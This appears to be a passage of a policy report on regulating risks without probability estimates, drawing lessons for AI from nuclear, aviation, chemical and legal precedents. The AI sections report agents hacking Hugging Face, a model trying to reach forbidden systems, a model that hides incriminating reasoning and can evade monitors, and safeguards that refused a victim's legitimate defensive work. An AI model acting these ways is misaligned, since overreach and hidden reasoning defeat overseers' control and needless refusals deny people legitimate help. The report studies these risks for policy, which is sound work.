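Japan created a new nuclear regulator in September 2012. Its rules, which took effect in 2013, require operators to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards, prevent a single cause from disabling every safety system, and prepare for damage to the core. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to keep portable equipment that can cool the fuel if any natural disaster cuts off power. Such equipment may also help in a disaster that planners did not foresee.

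### Aircraft

Early aircraft engineers tried to ensure that no single fault could bring down a plane. As planes grew more complex, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began to use numbers. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) explained that engineers could no longer always judge what a failure would do from tests and past experience alone. Its successor, *AC 25.1309-1B*, describes the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment.

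Manufacturers now have to pass two tests. *Section 25.1709*, the US rule for aircraft wiring, states both: a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", and it must not result from a single failure. In practice, "extremely improbable" means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness shows where that figure comes from. Regulators wanted failures of aircraft systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause one:

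(1 in 10 million) / 100 = 1 in a billion

Because nobody can test a new aircraft for a billion hours, engineers measure how often its parts fail and combine the results. If two parts fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, which meets the target.

The second test protects passengers if such calculations are wrong. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a part will fail only once in 10 billion hours, it generally can't make that part the only thing preventing a crash. A few hazards are exempt, including debris from a burst engine, for which separate rules require designers to limit the damage.

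Hidden failures can also make the calculation wrong. Suppose the second part is a backup that mechanics check every 10,000 hours, and nobody would notice if it failed between checks. On average, there is about a 5 percent chance that it has already failed, which raises the chance of losing both parts to about 1 in 2 million per hour, roughly 500 times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledged that existing rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. Since September 2024, manufacturers seeking certification have had to limit the likelihood of such combinations.

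The FAA still regulates a danger when it can't calculate the probability. Too many different events can lead to an emergency evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely one is, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for equipment such as escape slides and emergency lights. It also doesn't require manufacturers to include sabotage in their probability calculations, but other rules require specific protection against attackers, such as reinforced cockpit doors.

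The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 exposed a weakness in this system. Software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down automatically. An article from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, explains that Boeing first rated an MCAS failure as "major", two grades below catastrophic, after testing a small movement of the tail in a simulator. A "major" failure is allowed to occur once in 100,000 flight hours, a target that a single device can usually meet. The rating did not require a detailed analysis of individual component failures, so Boeing did not consider what would happen if a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly.

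Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let a single sensor trigger it. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the company did not fully communicate this to the FAA, which had left most of the assessment to Boeing. Reuters reported that the two crashes killed all 346 people aboard. The FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The ban on single failures did not protect passengers because it applies only to failures that someone has rated catastrophic.

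### Chemical plants

A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1990, Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for preventing chemical accidents. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) required plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse a worst-case release, however unlikely.

The EPA had first proposed that plants assume everything in a process escapes at once. Hundreds of people objected that a complex plant can't lose all its contents instantly, and called the scenario "non-credible". The EPA narrowed it to the largest quantity that could escape from one vessel or pipe. For most gases, the plant assumes the release takes ten minutes, in nearly still air that disperses the cloud slowly. It can take into account a wall or dike that would survive the accident, but not equipment that needs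 power or an operator, since explosions have destroyed such equipment. So the EPA required the worst case to be plausible, without considering how probable it was.

The National Safety Council's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a guide produced with the EPA, justifies analysing hazards without probabilities on the grounds that data on equipment failures and human error are too often unavailable. A plant draws a circle around a possible release to show how far away the release could cause harm. The plant has the lightest duties if no members of the public are inside the circle and it has had no accident with offsite effects in five years. Other plants must also analyse less extreme releases and run accident-prevention programmes.

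The worst-case circles are a poor guide to which plants need attention first. The National Safety Council points out that a safe plant and an unsafe one have similar hazards if they hold the same chemicals in the same quantities. Earthjustice and other campaign groups said in comments that more than 177 million Americans live in at least one worst-case zone. That is about half the population, too broad a category to be used by itself for setting priorities. The EPA mainly wanted the analysis to start a conversation between plants and their neighbours about prevention.

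The benefits of the wider accident-prevention programme are still in dispute. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidents. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 335 accidents with offsite effects from 2014 to 2023. It rejects the EPA's argument that a decline in accidents over those years shows existing programmes are sufficient, because the EPA did not strengthen the rules until 2024. The change was still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The duty to analyse a worst case was in force in February, when CustomsMobile last checked its *§ 68.20* page against the regulations.

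### Microbes on other worlds

Space agencies try not to carry living microbes to places where they might grow, such as the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. International guidelines limit the probability of contaminating such an ocean to 1 in 10,000 per mission. Engineers traditionally estimated this probability by multiplying the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the chance that each would survive the journey, reach water and reproduce.

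In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council advised NASA to stop multiplying these figures because scientists could not support many of them. If three of the inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of a million. The committee instead proposed a decision tree with seven yes-or-no questions. The first four are about whether the destination lacks liquid water, essential chemical elements, suitable physical conditions or a source of energy. The other three cover the spacecraft's chance of reaching a habitable place, the nutrients available there, and whether moderate heating would kill any microbes that could grow.

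One well-supported answer that rules out contamination is enough to avoid the strictest precautions, so an error about one barrier can't make a different, solid barrier look weaker. Without such an answer, the agency would have to sterilise the whole spacecraft or give up the mission. The committee kept some use of probability, since one question is whether the chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. That chance depends on orbits and ice, which scientists can model better than the growth of microbes on Europa.

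Space agencies did not adopt the decision tree. NASA's Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, still had to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, so there is little experience to show whether the tree would work better.

### Worst cases for governments and banks

British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible form of a danger after they discard highly unlikely variations. This gives hospitals and local authorities a common scale to plan for. The government also estimates the likelihood of each scenario in broad bands and publishes many of the results in its National Risk Register. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

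Planners can misjudge what is too unlikely to include. The 2017 register had a scenario for pandemic influenza with up to 750,000 deaths. Its scenario for other new infectious diseases had several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. COVID-19 was one of these other diseases, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In 2024, the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Some of the influenza preparations could have helped against any respiratory disease, but planners had paid too little attention to measures such as mass testing and contact tracing. The inquiry recommended that planners consider a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case.

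Bank regulators test whether banks could survive what the Bank of England calls a "severe but plausible" crisis. The regulator invents a recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and each bank's losses are calculated. A bank that would run short of capital may have to raise more. The regulator is choosing how strong a bank should be, so it does not need to know the probability of that exact recession.

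The US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks this way in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The exercise helped restore confidence in the banks, although unemployment that year averaged higher than in the test's pessimistic scenario. European tests were less successful. Ireland's main banks passed in July 2010, and the country needed an international rescue four months later. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and collapsed that October. The European scenarios understated the risk of government default, the kind of crisis regulators can easily leave out because it is embarrassing to describe.

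### Insuring attacks that have never happened

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it. Afterward, many excluded it because they could not estimate how often such attacks would happen. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and under which the government pays much of the cost of a very large attack. In 2019, Congress extended the programme through 2027.

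Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.7 billion in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $1.5 billion, for a total of $500 million. The government would pay the other $1.2 billion. The government charges nothing in advance for this protection, but can recover money through a surcharge on policyholders after an attack.

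The government therefore never had to set a price for an unprecedented attack. Insurers do set prices, using models in which experts estimate how often attacks will happen. But they also work out, without estimating any frequency, what they would lose if a large truck bomb exploded at a particular address, and they limit how much property they insure nearby. The federal survey about a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, also assumes an attack without estimating its frequency.

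The programme is weaker support for pricing AI catastrophes than it appears. It shows that an insurance market can function without a credible probability estimate if the government takes on the largest losses. It hasn't shown that the insurers' prices are right, since the government did not have to pay for any attack in the programme's first two decades.

### What carries over to AI

The billion-hour rule for aircraft does not carry over to AI threats because it relies on measured failure rates for parts. A filter's failure rate is a poor substitute because attackers, unlike aircraft parts, adapt to get past it.

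Aircraft engineers also benefit from stable designs. The FAA calls a system "conventional" only if its function, technology and use closely match those of approved systems already in common use. AI models rarely fit that definition, because developers keep replacing them and people find new uses for each one.

The ban on single failures is easier to borrow, since it doesn't require estimating a probability. A developer could require that no single failure lets a novice get help with a pathogen. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, a filter and a monitor built from the same AI model would count as one safeguard, because the same trick might fool both. Even two different safeguards on the developer's servers would fail together if someone stole the model. Screening by the companies that sell synthetic DNA would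 still work, so it is a more independent safeguard.

The aviation rule on hidden failures fits the sabotage scenario closely. A weakened monitoring tool does no harm until a later model exploits it, which becomes more likely the longer the weakness goes unnoticed. A developer can't calculate how often a model will attempt sabotage, but it can limit how long a weakened tool stays in use by testing it every day instead of only before each release. The same tests would also catch a tool that an engineer had weakened by mistake.

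Worst-case analysis is harder to apply to AI. A chemical tank can release no more than it holds, but a pathogen reproduces, and no one can say how much damage a misaligned model could do. If developers assumed the worst, many AI threats would end in the same global catastrophe, so the analysis would not help to rank them. It is more useful for a narrower question, such as what an attacker with a given budget could do if every safeguard that depends on an alert employee failed.

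Fukushima and the 737 MAX also show how much safety standards depend on the regulator. Japan's regulator did not require precautions while experts studied the 15-metre estimate, and the FAA relied on Boeing to assess its own software. AI developers have even more freedom under California's law, which lets them set their own thresholds. If they adopted the aviation rules without an independent authority checking their work, each company would still decide which of its failures to call catastrophic, as Boeing did with MCAS.

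## How courts and trade tribunals have treated risks without numbers

Regulators can be sued for ignoring a danger or for restricting a product because of a danger that may not exist. Judges have therefore had to decide whether officials can disregard a risk because nobody knows how likely it is, and how much evidence officials need before acting on a risk. None of the rulings below concerns AI, but they interpret words that AI laws now use, such as "foreseeable".

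### Worst cases in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Agencies often lack information they need for these studies. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, required them to obtain any essential information unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. In those cases, an agency that wanted to proceed had to write a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

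For example, a power plant's cooling system might suck in an unknown number of young fish. In 1981 guidance, the council said the agency should then consider the possible loss of the whole fishery, along with more likely and less drastic outcomes.

In 1983, the council proposed requiring worst-case analysis only for harms above an initial probability threshold. Critics objected that agencies would then study unlikely disasters less carefully, and the council withdrew the idea. But anyone could still make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

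The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) replaced the requirement with a rule that agencies disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm using generally accepted scientific methods. The rule defined "reasonably foreseeable" harms to include low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence, was not "pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason". Under that principle, which came from earlier court cases, agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

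Some people wanted the council to make agencies state the probability of each harm. The council declined, but encouraged agencies to include such figures when they were "relatively reliable". It also required agencies to report responsible opposing views, so that they could not pick the one theory that suited their project. The 1986 rule was therefore close to a plausibility standard. It set a test for the quality of the evidence instead of a minimum probability.

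A case about the new rule soon reached the Supreme Court. The US Forest Service had approved a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, without fully knowing how development would affect a herd of mule deer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a worst-case analysis even though the council had dropped the requirement. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what judges already required.

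In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not require agencies to analyze the worst case. Earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects despite uncertainty, but not by this method. The Court accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's argument that dwelling on highly speculative harms could distort decisions. It added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

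Five weeks before the *Robertson* decision, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska. A law review comment, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. Under the old rule, judges had required an agency to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo at a proposed oil port in Texas. But the 1986 rule that replaced it would also have covered such a spill, since tankers had broken up before and scientists could study the results. The disaster is therefore a better argument for studying unlikely catastrophes than for worst-case analysis in particular.

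The 1986 rule is no longer in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding regulations. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of them from April 11, 2025, and a second document with the same title (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The council explained that it may lack the authority to bind other agencies without that order, and did not argue that the test for unlikely catastrophes was bad.

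NEPA itself still requires agencies to address "reasonably foreseeable" effects, as an Interior Department rule restates (Federal Register, 2026). But no government-wide rule now specifies that these include unlikely catastrophes, and agencies are writing their own procedures. The Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Procedures* (2025) keep the phrase and emphasize the department's discretion over which issues to consider.

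Judges also have less room to overrule such choices. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Supreme Court decided in May 2025 that courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. It also held that an agency reviewing a Utah railway did not have to study separate projects at either end of the supply chain. A group trying to make an agency study a neglected threat would probably find it harder now than in 2006, when one group succeeded against the nuclear regulator.

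### Two nuclear plants

That case began when a utility applied to store spent nuclear fuel in 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and others asked the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the site. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the decision to grant a licence, that nobody could determine its likelihood, that the law no longer required worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

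In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for leaving terrorist attacks out of its environmental review. On likelihood, the court wrote that "the numeric probability of a specific attack is not required" to examine which weapons attackers might use, where the site was vulnerable, and how much radiation might escape. The NRC already did similar work when it told plants which attackers to defend against. In 1983, the agency had recommended using scenarios and expert judgment, expressed in numbers or words, where data on the causes of accidents were scarce.

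The judges added that the NRC had not shown the risk to be unquantifiable, and cited a commercial index of terrorism as evidence. This point is weaker, because an analyst can learn very little about the chance of an attack on one plant from an index that rates whole countries, but the rest of the court's argument doesn't depend on it.

The court also distinguished studying the effects of an attack from assuming the worst case. The groups had asked what range of effects was likely if terrorists attacked, and an engineer can answer that without knowing how likely an attack is or assuming the most extreme outcome.

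In 1988, the same court had excused the Air Force from studying nuclear war when it built an emergency radio network. Opponents argued that the network would make war more likely and would itself be a target, but the judges found both claims "remote and highly speculative". In 2006, the court found it inconsistent for the NRC to call terrorism speculative while carrying out a "top to bottom" security review to guard against it. The Air Force was also preparing for the war it declined to study, so this inconsistency can't fully explain why the cases came out differently. A better explanation is that terrorists have an obvious reason to attack a store of nuclear waste, whereas it is hard to see how a radio network would start a war.

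The utility took the case to the Supreme Court. According to the Department of Justice's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, one question was whether the NRC had to consider an attack even if the risk was not "sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The justices declined to hear the case.

The group gained little from its 2006 win, because the ruling required the NRC to reconsider but not to refuse the licence. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the same court agreed that the Navy had to address a possible attack on its site in downtown San Diego, but found that it had done enough.

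New Jersey made a similar demand for a study of an aircraft attack when the NRC considered letting the Oyster Creek plant run for another twenty years. The state lost in the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). Legal Planet's commentary *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts now disagreed.

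The Third Circuit agreed with New Jersey that the "mere assertion of unquantifiability" could not excuse the NRC from studying a risk, calling this "a true statement of the law". But the court required the state to show that the NRC could analyse the risk more meaningfully than it already had. The NRC had judged the risk of sabotage to be small, without giving a figure, and had concluded that the damage would be no worse than that from a severe accident, which it had studied. New Jersey offered no evidence against this.

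The courts' main disagreement was over responsibility. The Third Circuit held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to an agency's decision. An attack would require a crime by someone else and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it, and the NRC has no control over the airspace above a plant. The court compared the NRC with the makers of fertiliser used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, whom it had earlier found not responsible for the bombing. The court did not find that any step in an attack on a plant was impossible. A court can therefore decline to hold an agency responsible for a threat even when anyone can describe how it would cause harm.

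The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the NRC's security work. The Ninth Circuit treated it as a sign that the NRC took the threat seriously, while the Third Circuit held that taking precautions does not in itself create a duty to study a danger. The Third Circuit's approach has a practical advantage, because organisations would have a reason not to prepare for threats if doing so always created new legal duties.

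### Hormones in beef and diseases in salmon

World trade rules explicitly distinguish between the likelihood of harm and the potential for it, a distinction that NEPA leaves to judges. A 1995 agreement lets members of the World Trade Organization restrict imports to protect health if they base the restriction on a risk assessment. For pests and diseases that might enter a country, members must evaluate the "likelihood" of entry or spread. For additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, they need only evaluate the "potential" for harm to health.

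The organisation's Appellate Body interpreted both words in 1998. In *EC Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. A lower panel had interpreted "potential" as probability. The Appellate Body read it as possibility instead, and held that a risk did not have to reach any minimum size. It excluded only "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will do no harm.

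Europe still lost because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues people would eat in meat from treated cattle. One scientist estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases might come from such meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of hormone residues in meat.

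Europe also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that governments may consider misuse, since the risk that matters is the one in "human societies as they actually exist". However, Europe had not assessed how farmers might misuse the hormones or what harm would follow. An AI developer makes a similar omission if it tests a model with its safeguards working but not what happens when someone gets around them.

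In *Australia Salmon*, Canada challenged Australia's ban on uncooked salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. Because the ban concerned the entry of disease, Australia had to evaluate how likely that was, and the Appellate Body held that showing it was possible was not enough. Australia's report discussed the diseases but did not properly evaluate how likely each was to arrive and spread, or how much other precautions would reduce that likelihood. Australia had also been more lenient with imported bait fish and ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk.

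Even here, Australia did not have to express the likelihood as a number, because the Appellate Body allowed governments to describe it in words. It also allowed them to aim for no risk at all. The trade rules therefore control how a government reaches its decision more than how little risk it may accept.

The agreement also lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided it looks for more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Europe did not rely on this provision in the hormones case.

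### Antibiotics and hypothetical risk

European courts have also had to separate uncertain risks from imaginary ones. In December 1998, the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to livestock to speed their growth. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines less effective. The manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, challenged the ban in court.

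In 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that officials may not base a precaution on a "purely hypothetical" risk, one that rests on conjecture without scientific support. They could act before science had fully proved the danger, as long as the available data adequately supported the risk after as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed.

The court upheld the ban even though the EU's scientific advisers had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Officials could reject this conclusion if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality. For example, they cited an experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. The experiment showed that this disputed step could occur in a living animal, but it did not prove that resistance from farms would harm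 patients.

The court defined risk in terms of probability, as the EU's AI Act now does, but did not ask officials for a numerical estimate. It also did not let them demand "zero risk."

### Lead in gasoline and benzene at work

American judges have disagreed about how likely a harm must be before an agency can regulate it. In the 1970s, the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency act against fuels whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of lead additives argued that the EPA had to prove that lead from cars had harmed people.

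In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the appeals court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". A small chance of a great harm could therefore endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one. Expected loss follows the same reasoning, though the judges did not require the EPA to calculate anything.

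They also set limits, recalling in a footnote a case in which the chance of the worst kind of reactor accident was so low that a regulator needed to give it only minimal attention. Even a harm that was certain to occur might be too trivial to justify regulation.

The EPA had evidence that many people already had a lot of lead in their blood from other sources, that they absorbed more by breathing air polluted by cars, and that children could swallow lead in dust. No single study was conclusive, but the majority accepted the findings together and did not demand proof of every step from the exhaust pipe to the illness. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

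The Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case of 1980. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, on the principle that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe. Five of the nine justices rejected the new limit. Four of them said in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk.

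As examples, the opinion contrasted a one-in-a-billion risk of death from drinking chlorinated water, which would clearly not be significant, with a one-in-a-thousand risk from breathing gasoline vapour, which a reasonable person might well consider significant. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it did need a rough idea of the size of the risk, so a plausible path from low exposure to cancer was not enough.

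Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that, given the state of the science, OSHA could not estimate even roughly how many lives the stricter limit would save. On that view, the decision left workers to bear the risk until better evidence arrived.

The later history gives each side some support. In 1987, OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time estimating that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at the new one. The demand for a number had led the agency to produce one, and the estimated risk was far above one in a thousand. But OSHA had first issued the new limit in 1978, and the old one stayed in force for most of the nine years in between.

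*Ethyl* and Benzene interpret different laws and conflict less than they seem to. The harm in the Benzene case was fatal cancer among exposed workers, so the justices did not have to decide whether a much smaller probability of catastrophe would be significant. Such a probability could be significant under the reasoning in *Ethyl*.

### What made a risk foreseeable

Judges have generally not required officials to give a number, or even a past example, before calling a harm foreseeable. The amount of evidence they required depended on what officials would use it for. The Ninth Circuit required the NRC to study a possible attack on the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant even though the evidence for one was fairly thin, while OSHA had to know the approximate size of a risk before it could restrict a chemical. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask for stronger evidence for more restrictive measures.

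Courts and tribunals most often distinguished a plausible risk from conjecture by whether there was evidence about the particular danger in dispute. Europe relied on research about hormones in general in the hormones case and lost. It won the antibiotics case partly with an experiment on one step in the feared path to harm. By that test, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a particular model is good evidence about the pathogen scenario, whatever its result. A high score on a general biology exam is much weaker evidence. For sabotage, an experiment in which a model weakens a monitoring tool when given the chance would make the threat more than conjecture, but an argument that any intelligent system might deceive its makers probably would not.

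The Third Circuit's question about responsibility may also arise with AI, because a terrorist who misuses a model is as independent of its developer as the World Trade Center bombers were of the fertiliser companies. A developer would have some difficulty using that independence as a defence under California's AI law. The law covers models that help people with weapons of mass destruction, so the legislature evidently did not think that another person's crime always ends the developer's responsibility.

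## What happened when companies acted before a threat was confirmed

Courts have usually judged a precaution by what officials knew when they took it. AI companies also sometimes act before a threat is confirmed, adding safeguards when their tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Later evidence has confirmed the suspected ability in only one of the three best-documented cases.

| Model | Decision | Suspected ability | Later finding |
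|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards | Significantly helping people with basic scientific training to get, make or use weapons of mass destruction | Unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | July 17, 2025: High rating for biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helping a novice to cause severe biological harm | Unconfirmed |
| Astra (OpenAI) | August 7, 2026: stricter security and a pause in some work | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | OpenAI confirmed it on September 1, 2026 |

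### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that seemed to need them. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, well below its threshold for weapons, but that model had improved on some related tests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company wanted time to test and refine the safeguards before they became necessary.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Neither result showed that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, acknowledged in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

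Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under the older safeguards because the model had improved less and was not close to the threshold. Anthropic therefore used test results to decide which new models needed the newer safeguards.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that block dangerous answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said they needed a moderate amount of extra computing. It expected them to block some legitimate requests by mistake, though only within a narrow range, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

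Later evidence about the threat is mixed. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices who used language models from mid-2025 did no better on the three most important tasks than novices who used only the internet. This result is evidence against the concern for models of that generation, although the trial did not cover every step of an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had banned accounts after researchers tried to use its models for work that could aid biological weapons development. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological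 weapons*.

Those cases make it more plausible that weapons developers will turn to AI models. They provide little evidence about Opus 4's threshold, because it concerned people with basic training and the cases involved researchers using models more than six months later.

### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it High for biology and chemistry, though the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold for that rating. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements, each too small to matter alone, could together carry a model across. This is a good argument for acting early, because a company that only compares each model with the one before it may never find a step large enough to justify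 new safeguards.

The test results could have supported either rating. The model did no better than its predecessors on questions about fixing virology experiments, though all the models beat the average human expert's score of 40 percent. It scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert on a test about errors in common laboratory procedures. It did best on questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

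OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could make even a somewhat experienced attacker lose months of work.

The High rating did not stop the launch. The main harm was probably to biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards blocked, and outsiders have no good way to count them. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

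OpenAI gave the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. Such a rating can last for years unconfirmed, because the threat is even harder to rule out for a more capable successor. Companies that act whenever they cannot rule out a threat should therefore expect most of the burden to be permanent unless they keep paying for better tests.

### Astra

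Astra is the strongest case for the trigger. After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did have the ability. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, its staff would have spent those weeks using a model with this ability under weaker controls.

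OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and a spokesperson said the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. The cannot-rule-out trigger doesn't account for all of this delay, because OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

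OpenAI was largely alone in delaying. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

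The precautions also burdened users. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI warned everyone else that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also conceded, in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

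Hugging Face had already had this problem with another company's safeguards. While responding to the July attack, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because of a safeguard meant to stop hackers. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead.

OpenAI confirmed only a capability. For that capability to lead to a catastrophe, either someone would have to get past Astra's safeguards or the model would have to attack on its own, and then the defenders of some vital system would have to fail. OpenAI's tests offer some evidence on whether Astra would attack on its own. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may therefore be more capable of causing a disaster than the earlier model but less likely to attempt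 one.

That result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, because Astra may be better than Sol at hiding bad behaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

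### The Hugging Face incident

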